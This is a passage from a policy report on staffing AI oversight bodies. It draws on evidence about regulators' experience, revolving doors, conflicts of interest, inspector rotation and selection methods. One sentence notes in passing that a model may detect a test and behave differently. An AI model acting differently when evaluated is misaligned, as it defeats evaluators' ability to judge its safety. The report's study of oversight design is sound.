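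After Lewis controlled for differences such as programme type and budget, programmes run by political appointees scored 5 to 6 points lower than those run by career civil servants, about the gap between the 90th and 95th percentiles. Lewis then examined which parts of the managers' backgrounds were associated with higher scores.

| Background | Career managers | Senate-confirmed appointees | Link with the programme's score |
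|---|---|---|---|
| Had worked in the same bureau before | 71% | 25% | 4 to 6 points higher |
| Average time in the post | 38 months | 20 months | 2 to 2.5 points higher for 10 more months, levelling off after 7 to 10 years |
| Had managed elsewhere in the public sector or in the same bureau | 91% | 77% | None found |
| Had managed in the private or nonprofit sector | 4% | 46% | None found |
| Had worked in another federal department | 18% | 36% | None found |

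A master's degree or doctorate did not predict better scores either. The experience that helped was specific to the bureau, so the study gives little support for appointing someone to oversee AI because they ran a different agency well.

The pattern is suggestive but not conclusive. When Lewis also allowed for differences between departments, the links with bureau experience and time in the post became smaller and less certain. Career managers may also have been better at answering the budget office's questions without running better programmes. Only about 7% of the programmes were regulatory.

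Programmes whose chiefs served fixed terms scored 11 to 13 points higher than others, one of the largest differences in the study and about twice the gap between career managers and appointees. Few chiefs had fixed terms, and the agencies of those who did may have differed in other ways. But a fixed term could protect an overseer from political pressure and give them time to learn the job.

### Silicon Valley Bank

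Experienced organisations can still act too late. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, grew from about $50 billion in assets at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and by late 2022 its unrealised losses exceeded its capital. On March 9, 2023, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next day.

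The bank's supervisors had 31 open findings against it when it failed, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners saw weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They rated its management satisfactory until August 2022. Soon afterwards they started planning an enforcement agreement, which was still a draft when the bank collapsed.

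The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* describes the approach as "too deliberative," because staff kept collecting evidence while they sought consensus. In autumn 2021 a new team considered rating the bank's governance poor. It held back partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. Staff also described pressure since 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof.

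Supporters of experience can reply that escalation is part of a supervisor's skill, and that these supervisors did it badly. But the Federal Reserve had supervised banks for more than a century, and some of the delay came from its established routines. It also didn't recognise that its supervision was failing. In 2022 its board in Washington rated the San Francisco office's supervision of large banks "Strong," the highest of four grades.

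Silicon Valley Bank's examiners also had the wrong kind of experience. Until mid-2021 about three of them worked on the bank full time, and their background was mostly in smaller, simpler banks. Colleagues said this background made some of the bank's weaknesses harder for the examiners to see, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The examiners also trusted the bank's good financial results too much.

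The large-bank team that took over, by contrast, concentrated on governance and risk-management processes and paid too little attention to the bank's deteriorating finances. The Federal Reserve's surveillance staff had identified the bank as having some of the largest unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity. The team still scheduled its review of interest-rate risk for May 2023, and the bank failed in March.

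Staffing was also a problem. Supervisors' hours on the bank fell from 7,919 in 2019 to 6,872 in 2020, although it was growing fast. Across the Federal Reserve, supervision staff fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while bank assets grew by 37%. More staff might have caught the problem sooner, but the case is still evidence against treating years in oversight as a qualification on their own. Experience helped little when the bank no longer resembled those the examiners knew, or when their organisation made it hard to act on a concern.

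### Recent staff losses at US regulators

Recent cuts at federal agencies such as the FDIC may eventually provide better evidence. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons and is separate from the NRC, has lost more staff than it had recently gained and has cut back its oversight of nuclear material security. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* describes the agency's current workload as its largest since the Cold War.

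The NRC expects a big increase in applications to license advanced reactors. In September 2026, GAO's *Nuclear Power* called on the agency to improve how it assesses its workforce needs. These assessments matter for experience as well as staff numbers, because an agency that does not know which skills it needs may not notice when the last person who has one of them leaves.

Researchers could learn more from these cuts than from the Dallas move if offices lose different kinds of staff. Dismissing recent recruits removes mostly inexperienced people, while offers to resign may attract staff near retirement. If two offices each lost a fifth of their inspectors, but one lost mainly veterans and the other mainly recruits, a later difference in how many defects they found would help separate the effect of experience from that of headcount.

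Such a study could not rely on the number of recorded violations, because the NRC's new approach to minor findings will probably lower it anyway. The agency is also adopting AI, which an official said has cut months off licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). If researchers measured only speed, this could hide the effects of losing experienced staff.

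### When experience in an older field misleads

Veterans of other industries could misjudge AI developers much as small-bank examiners misjudged Silicon Valley Bank. A developer may replace a model within months, whereas a nuclear inspector can expect most of a plant's equipment to be the same on the next visit. A model may also detect a test and behave differently, which a loan does not do when an examiner looks at it. An inspector who has learned to associate orderly records with a safe plant could trust a developer too readily because its records are orderly.

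Some skills should transfer anyway, because preserving evidence, pressing a reluctant manager and writing a finding that survives an appeal are similar in a bank, a reactor and an AI company. The ability to judge a problem's severity probably transfers less well, because people learn it from earlier cases in the same field. A former bank examiner could therefore run the interviews in an AI inspection while a model evaluator decides which answers are alarming.

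### A new body or a desk in an existing regulator

Governments that want institutional experience can add AI staff to an existing regulator, as New York did when it put its frontier AI office in its financial regulator. The new staff would have lawyers, trained examiners and appeal procedures from the start. But they would compete with the regulator's main work for money and attention, and their managers might fall back on familiar methods, such as reviewing committee minutes, when they needed to find out whether a safety test worked.

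A new body can choose people and methods suited to AI. But it starts in some ways like the Dallas office in 1984, with many trainees, few veterans and little knowledge of the firms it oversees. In Lewis's study, managers' previous experience in the same bureau was associated with better scores, and none of a new body's first managers can have that experience. If its leaders keep changing, as they have at the American testing centre, it will also be slow to build its own experience.

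A new body could shorten this period by borrowing inspectors from bank and nuclear regulators. They could lead its first examinations alongside model evaluators, so that each group learns from the other. The comparison with 1986 is imperfect, since the visitors to Dallas already understood thrifts. Regulators that are short of staff may also refuse to lend their best people, but the new body could recruit inspectors who have recently left those agencies.

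The better choice probably depends on the job. An existing regulator with a few model evaluators could check whether a developer followed its own safety framework. A new body with borrowed inspectors seems more promising for deciding whether a frontier model is safe, provided its head has a fixed term and it can pay enough to keep its evaluators.

Either kind of body should hire before its duties begin. The Federal Reserve's large-bank team became responsible for Silicon Valley Bank in June 2021 but was not fully staffed until August 2022. In those 14 months the bank's assets grew from about $161 billion to $211 billion. Illinois will require its first audits from January 2028, so the agencies that will receive them have about 13 months to find people who can interpret them.

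## Whether industry ties cost more than the knowledge they bring

Many of the people best qualified to oversee frontier AI have worked for a developer or may want to. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, used to work for OpenAI, according to GovAI, a research group that Leung helped to found. People disagree about whether technical knowledge or independence should come first, but such a career may be both a qualification and a conflict of interest.

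It is also unclear whether the hope of a job at a developer makes an evaluator more lenient or more rigorous. The evaluator might go easy on the company, which economists call rent seeking. But a developer may want to hire people who are good at finding flaws, and an evaluator who knows this has a reason to look harder. In that case, banning evaluators from taking such jobs would weaken oversight.

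### Evidence that ties can help

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017) provides an unusually direct measurement of this trade-off in medical research, using the committees of scientists who score grant applications for NIH. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

Applicants whom reviewers cite may be better scientists, so Li compared applicants at the same meeting who were cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary members, whose scientific qualifications are similar. To measure quality, Li counted later citations to the proposed work, which many rejected applicants had published anyway.

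*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), an early draft of a later published paper, covered almost 100,000 funding applications. It found that each additional permanent reviewer whose work was close to the applicant's raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation in the application's quality. Reviewers favoured work like their own, but they were also better at telling good projects in their area from bad ones. The published paper concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. Excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

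This net benefit is small and might not carry over to AI. A biased AI evaluator could approve a dangerous model, which is more serious than wasting some grant money on a mediocre project. The grant reviewers also had no prospect of a job with the applicants.

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them later joined private law firms. The researchers counted a lawyer as tougher if the case produced larger damages, led to criminal proceedings or included charges against the company's chief executive.

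In cases with damages, SEC lawyers who left for private firms won larger amounts than their colleagues, but the two groups otherwise differed little. The differences were clearest among lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a typical firm, those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of this specialisation won 28% higher damages, and their cases were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive.

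These lawyers may have been more able, though the researchers tried to control for this. Either way, a ban on such moves would have a drawback, because the SEC would lose strong applicants or its lawyers would lose a reason to work hard.

The study also found some signs of leniency. Lawyers bound for specialist firms got weaker results on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's leaders, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff. In both situations, a firm might care more about a lawyer's connections. An article in ProMarket gives another reason for doubt. If firms wanted only skill in proving fraud, SEC lawyers would also join the leading firms that sue companies on behalf of investors. But SEC lawyers don't join these firms, even though the work needs similar skills and can pay just as well.

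The study's biggest gap is that deHaan and colleagues could examine only cases the SEC had filed. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer might do so by never bringing a case.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), covers banking as a whole, using CVs that more than 35,000 current and former regulators had posted on a networking site (Cochrane 2014). More people moved in both directions between banks and regulators during periods of intense enforcement. If banks gave jobs as a reward for leniency, they should hire fewer regulators at those times. Lucca and colleagues think the pattern fits "regulatory schooling," in which people take regulatory jobs partly to gain knowledge that banks will later pay for.

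This is weaker evidence about individual behaviour than the SEC study, because total flows cannot show whether someone was lenient towards the bank that hired them. The researchers' retention findings are more useful for designing rules. According to Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, 88% of those who started in regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. The best educated tended to leave soonest. A strict bar on later jobs could therefore deter the people an AI institute finds hardest to recruit.

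### Evidence that ties distort decisions

The best evidence of harm comes from US patent examiners, many of whom leave to join law firms that file patent applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about 1.02 million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each narrow technical group, so examiners could not easily pick strong applications from firms they liked.

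Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The lower figure comes from comparing each examiner's decisions about the future employer with the same examiner's decisions about other firms, and adjusting for each firm's usual success rate, so an examiner's general leniency or a firm's good applications cannot explain it.

But an examiner might have joined a firm because its applications were impressive, so Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this in several ways. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms in their future employer's postal district, where they might have hoped to work. The extra leniency towards future employers averaged about 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7 points in weak ones. Examiners who later left for law firms favoured firms near their old universities, while those who stayed at the patent office did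 not.

Patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests that these decisions were worse. Yet patents that the same examiners granted to other firms received 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by colleagues who stayed. The examiners who left may have been better at the job in general but worse at it when a possible employer was involved. If so, keeping them out of the patent office altogether would have prevented this narrower problem but lost their good work on other applications.

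Regulators can learn what leniency brings by watching what happened to their predecessors, as De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*. This requires no secret deal, so rules against bribery would not catch it.

Payments during service can matter too. Expert panels advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve drugs, and many members have worked for drug companies. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) studied 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members who had no ties, those with a financial tie only to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor, and those who sat on advisory boards only for that company had 4.97 times the odds.

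For a drug that a member without ties would support half the time, these figures imply support of about 60% and 83%. Some of the difference may arise because companies invite experts who already like their drugs.

Members with ties to both the company and its competitors had an odds ratio of 1.16, which was not clearly different from 1. This estimate is too imprecise to show that several ties cancel out. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.75, which includes the 1.49 for members with a single tie. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) reports that members who took speaking or similar fees from both sides were less likely than unpaid members to support the company. This fits the idea that competing ties are less harmful, but the finding covers only one of several types of payment that Pham-Kanter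 examined.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Tie | Could toughness help the person get hired? | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Similar research | No job at stake | A large committee | More bias, but better judgement |
| deHaan and colleagues | Later job at a law firm | Yes, because big penalties are public | SEC lawyers and their agency | Mostly tougher |
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Later job at the firm that filed the application | Probably not, because refusals hurt the firm's clients | In practice, one examiner | More lenient |
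| Pham-Kanter | Payments from the drug's maker | Probably not | A panel that votes | More lenient if the tie was to that company alone |

Industry ties seem most likely to do harm when the overseer is tied to the company under review. An SEC lawyer could be harsh towards an accused company and still impress a law firm that might hire them, and strict enforcement might even bring that firm clients. But a patent examiner who refused an application disappointed the firm that might be hiring. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) also notes that findings differ from agency to agency.

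Industry ties also affect outcomes more when one person decides alone than when a panel votes. Supervisors at the patent office mostly approved examiners' decisions without much checking, so examiners in effect decided alone. On a panel, one biased vote often doesn't change the result. Suppose 11 members vote on a drug, and 10 of them are each equally likely to vote yes or no. The last member's vote is decisive only if the others split evenly, which happens about 25% of the time. If an industry tie raises that member's chance of voting yes from 50% to 60%, the drug's chance of winning a majority rises by about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 10 points if that member decided alone.

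This may be why the campaign group Public Citizen found, in a study of 221 FDA meetings, that excluding members with conflicts of interest would not have changed the results, according to the Pink Sheet. But the calculation doesn't account for persuasion, and a respected member with a tie might sway several others before the vote.

AI evaluators seem more like patent examiners than SEC lawyers, because their most attractive potential employers are the developers they evaluate. There are so few frontier developers that almost every evaluation concerns a possible employer. But being tough demonstrates an evaluator's skill more clearly in some parts of the work than in others. Breaking a model's safeguards in six hours demonstrates a skill that developers want, while arguing that a model is too risky to release costs the developer money and may demonstrate little that it would hire someone for.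 If the hope of a job does bias evaluators, it will probably affect their overall judgements of risk before it affects their search for specific flaws.

### Conflict rules for a small pool of experts

California removed a 12-month cooling-off period from AB 1405, and the patent study suggests that this was a mistake if auditors make important judgements alone. But a cooling-off period limits where specialists can work. If there were five frontier developers and an evaluator had examined all five in the past year, a one-year bar on joining developers they had examined would close most of their job market. If the institute assigned each evaluator to only two developers, the same bar would leave three open, but the evaluator would have fewer companies to compare.

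An oversight body could also pay people during the wait, since losing good applicants would be far worse than the expense. Even then, a one-year wait only delays the reward, and the restrictions can have gaps. The SEC's one-year rule stops former senior officials from appearing before the agency for a client, but not from advising behind the scenes, according to POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*. For junior evaluators who leave for a developer, it may be better to review their recent work, as the Federal Reserve does, because a review takes a colleague only a few days and does not stop anyone from taking a job.

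Rules about past jobs seem less urgent. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and those who had not. However, former AI company staff may still own shares in their old employer, and such holdings need a separate rule.

The terms on which Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, sold his Anthropic stake are a useful model. He sold it and his stakes in two other AI companies after his appointment in June 2023, but at their value when he was appointed, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. He therefore could not profit from any rise in their value after he took the job. He also gave up any personal gain from a stake in a fourth company.

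This removes a direct financial reward without losing any of the person's knowledge, so it probably offers the best trade-off of these rules. But it can deter recruits. An engineer who sells $2 million of shares to take a government job gives up $4 million if the shares later triple in value. A body that cannot compensate people for this may do better to recruit engineers who left before their shares were worth much, or university staff. Stanford lent a political scientist to the US institute at no cost to the government, according to *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*.

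Overseers with a conflict of interest can recuse themselves from the decisions it affects. This works well if the conflict is narrow and someone else can do the work. In AI, the person who steps aside may be the only one who understands the developer's systems, and Li's results suggest that the remaining reviewers would make worse decisions.

An overseer with industry ties may also have to recuse themselves from too much of the job. In 2026 Matt Clifford took a role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a British agency that funds research and does not oversee AI companies. Officials agreed that he would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked whether some conflicts were too great for recusal. Clifford resigned two days later. According to a letter from the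 science minister, McDonald (2026), during his transition period he had to avoid decisions that could give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, and ARIA could not agree any partnership with the company. If a funding agency needed rules this broad, an AI oversight body's chair who had the same tie could hardly do the job.

One compromise is to let experts with industry ties give written advice and answer questions, while people without ties write the conclusion. Those writing it would need to know enough to challenge the advice, and a record of the advice would let others check it for bias later. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes a test the FDA has used, under which an expert with a conflict of interest could take part if the need for that person outweighed the risk. In a small field, almost everyone may seem indispensable, so a body overseeing AI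 should have to show that it first looked for someone without a conflict.

A panel could include experts with ties to different developers, alongside members with none. This keeps more knowledge than excluding everyone with ties, and makes it harder for one company's allies to control the result. It will not correct a bias that the whole industry shares. For example, experts from rival developers may disagree about whose model is safer but all prefer standards that let companies release models quickly.

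Members without technical backgrounds may also have ties to industry. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) notes that the FDA has given less attention to panel members whose advocacy groups take drug company money. Checks at appointment also miss later rewards. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 66 of 107 doctors who advised the FDA on drug approvals later received payments from drug companies. An AI panel could require its members to declare their income for a few years after they leave, which would cost little.

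A small body could sensibly start with strict rules on owning shares, declarations of later income, a review of departing evaluators' work and at least two people involved in every important judgement. Longer cooling-off periods make most sense for the few leaders who can decide what the body publishes.

### What data would settle the question for AI

Nobody has published a study of AI evaluators like the one on patent examiners. Such a study would need records of who made each judgement, which developer it concerned and where that person later worked. Researchers could then compare how each evaluator treated a future employer with how they treated other developers. Assigning evaluators to developers at random, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors, would stop them from choosing companies they already admired.

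An oversight body could get an answer sooner by having two evaluators, one with ties to a developer and one without, judge the same safety claims separately. If evaluators with ties accepted 60% of the claims and those without accepted 50%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 390 independent judgements from each group. At eight claims per safety report, that would take nearly 50 reports, so institutes in several countries would probably have to pool their results. Having both groups judge the same claims would reduce the number of judgements needed, but relying on the same few evaluators would increase it.

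Evaluators with industry ties might accept more of a developer's claims than other evaluators do because they are biased, or because they know the developer well and have good reasons to trust the claims. To tell the difference, researchers would have to track which claims later evidence contradicted. If evaluators with ties accepted more of those claims than the others did, their knowledge was not making up for their leniency.

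Institutes also need to measure how much expertise their conflict-of-interest rules keep out. They could record how many candidates turn down a job because of a waiting period or a forced sale of shares, and how those candidates had scored in the selection process. Without these records, institutes could not weigh the expertise they lost against the conflicts they prevented.

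## What studies find when they compare the three qualities directly

Most studies of overseers examine one quality in one field, so their results are hard to compare. The Gujarat experiment on auditors' incentives measured false pollution readings, while the study of the Dallas office's staff losses measured risky lending. These outcomes have no common scale, so comparing the two results cannot establish whether independence matters more than experience.

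The size of the effect also depends on the size of the change being studied. The changes in Gujarat and Dallas were both drastic, so a study of one extra training course would probably find a smaller effect than either of them had, even if knowledge mattered most of the three qualities.

A fair comparison would use a single measure to judge the results of overseers who do the same job but differ in several qualities. A few studies of factory auditors and government inspectors come close to this.

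### Nearly 17,000 factory audits

Many brands pay auditors to check whether their suppliers follow rules on matters such as child labour, working hours, pay and fire safety. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out all of them between 2004 and 2009 and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

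The researchers compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain the results. They also adjusted for the number of previous audits at each factory, because factories tend to fix problems over time. The company said it assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably did not send its best auditors to the worst factories.

| Difference between audits | Quality it mostly reflects | Change in violations reported per audit | Clearly different from zero? |
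|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, not the buyer | Independence | −0.55 | Yes |
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | Familiarity with the site | −0.28 | Yes |
| The longest-serving member has 6 years at the company, not 2 | Institutional experience | +0.57 | Yes |
| The best-trained member has taken four more courses | Knowledge of labour law and audit methods | +0.56 | Yes |
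| Someone on the team has a graduate degree | General education | +0.18 | No |

Matching the effect of having the buyer pay therefore takes about four extra courses, or four more years of experience for a fairly new auditor. But four courses is a big difference, since the best-trained member of an average team had taken just over two. A more typical difference of one standard deviation (1.7 courses or 2 years) adds about 0.24 violations in each case, less than half the effect of who pays.

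Independence ranks first on this measure, though an auditing company may find it easier to train its staff than to persuade buyers to pay. The result for training is less certain than those for payment and experience. When Short and colleagues looked only at teams of two or more, or left out each factory's first audit, the effects of training and of an earlier visit shrank by more than a third and were no longer clearly different from zero.

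These counts include only reported violations, and nobody knows how many each factory really had. The payment result probably does reflect weaker auditing, because changing who pays does not make a factory safer. Buyers nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested they did not base that decision on a factory's record.

It is harder to tell whether trained auditors found more real violations or raised more false alarms. Managers told the researchers that experienced auditors learn tricks such as detecting child labour when the children are absent on audit day, which suggests some of the extra violations are real. Earlier research on government inspectors found that beginners often cite everything because they lack the confidence to judge which problems matter. If new factory auditors do the same, veterans may be better at finding serious violations than the counts suggest.

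### Experience in general and familiarity with one site

In the factory data, auditors with more years of experience reported more violations, while auditors who had visited the same factory before reported fewer. Experience may teach auditors to recognize faults. Returning auditors may report fewer violations because they look where they looked last time or trust managers they have come to like, but they may also understand the factory better and raise fewer false alarms.

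Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) used later product recalls as their outcome, which helps to separate these explanations. Their paper, *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, studied the FDA's inspections of medical device plants from 2000 to 2006. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) reports totals of 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls, from 2,244 plants.

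Inspection results predicted recalls well when the investigator was new to the plant, but became unreliable as the same investigator returned. Regardless of the inspection result, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third.

In most versions of the analysis, an investigator's inspections at other plants made almost no difference to recall risk. When Ball and colleagues tracked the same investigators over time, each inspection at another plant was associated with a recall risk about 1% lower. General experience therefore seems to have been harmless and perhaps useful, while repeated visits to the same plant were associated with worse outcomes.

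More recalls could also be a sign of good oversight, since an investigator who knows a plant well might uncover a faulty product and prompt a recall. But if familiar investigators were finding more serious problems, one might expect them to give the worst grade more often, and they did not. The FDA might also send the same investigator back to plants it is worried about, which could explain the extra recalls, although a plant's previous grade did not predict whether its next investigator would be a familiar one.

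Similarly, *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found that inspectors new to a Florida restaurant reported 13% to 18% more violations than inspectors on their second visit, after adjusting for how strict each inspector was. Jin and Lee think inspectors probably pay closer attention the first time they see a restaurant.

### Differences among drug inspectors

Macher, Mayo and Nickerson (2011), in *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap*, found considerable differences among FDA inspectors that depended partly on training and experience. An earlier draft, *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, gives more detail, though its figures may differ from the final ones. It covers 14,162 inspections of drug plants by 783 investigators from 1990 to 2003. The outcome studied was whether an inspection led to "official action," the most serious of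 three grades.

An investigator who had carried out 10 inspections in the previous 12 months was 20 percentage points more likely to find grounds for official action than one who had carried out 5. Inspections from the year before that did not have the same effect, so the skill may fade quickly without practice. Yet Short and colleagues cite the published article as evidence that more experienced government inspectors are less strict. The effect of experience may depend on whether researchers count recent inspections or a whole career.

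The results for training were mixed. Investigators who had taken a course on sterilisation were about 26 percentage points more likely to find grounds for official action, while those who had taken a course on making active ingredients were about 33 points less likely. The second course may have prevented false alarms, because an investigator who understands how a plant makes its ingredients may recognise that an unusual process is safe. The number of sanctions may therefore be a poor measure of whether training worked.

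Macher and colleagues did not measure investigators' ties to industry. They argue that the hope of a job with a drug company is unlikely to explain all the differences, because it would not explain why training and recent practice made some investigators stricter. This argument is reasonable, but it does not show how much such ties matter.

### For and against rotation

The evidence on repeat visits favours rotation. According to INFORMS, never sending an investigator to the same device plant twice could prevent about 20% of recalls, or 100 a year, for an extra $800,000 in travel. That seems cheap, at about $8,000 per recall prevented. The estimate holds only if investigators' familiarity with a plant causes these recalls, but nobody has tested this by assigning investigators at random.

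Extra travel adds fares and may also drive investigators to quit. In November 2024, GAO reported that the FDA was generally losing drug investigators faster than it hired them, which left it with many inexperienced ones. The FDA attributed the losses partly to how often investigators had to travel and in what conditions. A rotation scheme that drives away veterans would bring fresh attention but reduce general experience.

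Rotation can also make oversight less predictable. Manufacturers and FDA investigators told Macher and colleagues that plants hesitate to improve their production methods because a different investigator might object. A plant that changes nothing can at least point out that the last investigator approved its current methods. An AI developer might likewise keep an outdated safety test because earlier evaluators accepted it.

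A complicated organisation also takes time to learn. METR's investigators at OpenAI had to return twice before they could correct problems in their early data, and if a new team had gone each time, it might have repeated the same mistakes. The studies of repeat visits mostly concern places where a competent inspector who is new to the site can do a good inspection within days, which may not be possible at a frontier developer.

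Alternating investigators may keep most of the benefits. In the device data, recall risk was about 22% higher with each consecutive return by the same investigator, but about 40% lower with each return after a colleague's visit. Only 423 of the 1,570 repeat visits came after a colleague's, and the true reduction could plausibly be from 25% to 50%. But the result makes sense, because the colleague can catch what the first investigator missed, and the first investigator still knows the plant when they return.

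An AI oversight body could have two evaluators take turns leading each developer's reviews. This would need fewer people than a ban on repeat visits, and each evaluator could read the other's files before starting. But they could still share a blind spot or defer to the same cautious manager. Having two organisations alternate, as federal and state bank supervisors do, could help with that.

Nuclear regulators cannot use these studies to judge whether 10 years is too long for a resident inspector. Device investigators visited occasionally, while residents see their plant every day and so have far more opportunity to learn and to become complacent.

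Better tools may also help keep inspectors attentive. *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* (Jin and Lee, 2013) found that Florida's restaurant inspectors detected 11% more violations after the state gave them a handheld device that reminded them of 1,000 possible ones. A similar list could remind AI evaluators to check, for example, whether a test gave the model enough time. Such a list would be less useful for problems nobody has seen before.

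### Why expertise can look unimportant

The factory audits do not show that education is unimportant. Nearly all the auditors had a bachelor's degree, so the study cannot show how people without one would have done. Only 13% of teams included anyone with a graduate degree, which makes the effect of having one hard to estimate. The results are compatible with anything from 0.1 fewer violations per audit to 0.5 more, and the upper end is almost as large as the effect of who pays.

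Range restriction can also distort comparisons between qualities. Suppose knowledge and independence are unrelated among candidates, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with good oversight. An employer then hires for knowledge, which halves the spread of knowledge among its staff but leaves independence as varied as before. Among the staff, the correlation with good oversight falls to about 0.28 for knowledge and rises slightly to about 0.55 for independence. Independence now looks twice as important as knowledge, although the two matter equally.

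This probably affects some of the best evidence for independence. Auditors in Gujarat already needed relevant degrees, so their knowledge varied less than the general population's, while the experiment changed their incentives a great deal. The opposite could happen at an AI evaluator with strict conflict-of-interest rules. If none of its staff had financial ties to developers, a study of them would find that such ties explained nothing.

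### Whether the qualities add or multiply

If the qualities add together, an overseer can make up for a lack of independence with more knowledge. If they multiply, a near-zero in one cancels the others. Finding and reporting a defect seems closer to multiplication, because the overseer has to see the evidence, recognise the problem and then report it:

share of defects reported = share visible × share recognised × share disclosed

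An expert who can see 90% of the defects and recognises 80% of those, but discloses only 5% of what they recognise, will report under 4% of the total. Raising disclosure to 10% would double the share reported, while perfect recognition would raise it only to 4.5%. An oversight body should therefore find out which quality it lacks most before deciding what to improve.

To test this, researchers need overseers with every combination of two qualities. Suppose four groups examine systems with 100 known defects, and the first three groups report the numbers below. The two theories differ only in what they predict for the fourth group.

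| Group | Defects reported if qualities add | Defects reported if qualities multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, paid by the company | 10 | 10 |
| Trained, paid by the company | 20 | 20 |
| Untrained, paid independently | 20 | 20 |
| Trained, paid independently | 30 | 40 |

Short and colleagues have data on all four kinds of team but did not report this comparison. Their statistical model assumes that the factors multiply, with each changing the number of violations by a fixed percentage, so it can't test that assumption. They could check whether training made a smaller percentage difference when suppliers paid. Suppliers or their agents paid for more than half of the audits, so both groups would be large.

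In a team, the quality that matters most may differ from one step to another. Only one member has to recognise a defect, so an expert can make up for colleagues who know less. If two people each recognise 40% of defects and their misses are unrelated, together they will recognise 64%. But if one person controls the final report, that person's conflicts of interest can undo the team's work. This is a reason to hold whoever signs the report to the strictest rules on independence.

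An experiment with AI evaluators would need to be large. In the example, training adds an average of 15 reported defects, while the two theories' predictions for one group differ by 10. If results vary by the same amount within each of the four groups, detecting that difference would take about nine times as many evaluators as detecting the effect of training. Frontier AI probably has too few evaluators for this, so researchers may have to start with a larger profession, such as computer security auditors.

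## Whether credentials, exams and interviews identify good overseers

An oversight body has to choose its staff before it can see how they perform. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well CVs, interviews and tests predict performance in ordinary jobs. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examines the main meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. It concludes that the common methods are still useful but predict performance considerably less well than researchers had thought.

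A follow-up by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compares their estimates with those in Schmidt and Hunter's influential 1998 summary. The table's last column converts each revised coefficient, r, into the chance that the higher scorer of two random applicants would do the job better. If scores and performance follow bell curves, this chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians.

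| Method | What it measures | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Chance that the higher scorer is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | Answers to the same job-related questions, scored against set criteria | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job-knowledge test | What the candidate already knows about the work | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | Performance on a realistic piece of the job | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
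| Cognitive test | General reasoning ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | The interviewer's overall impression | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | Time spent in work | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

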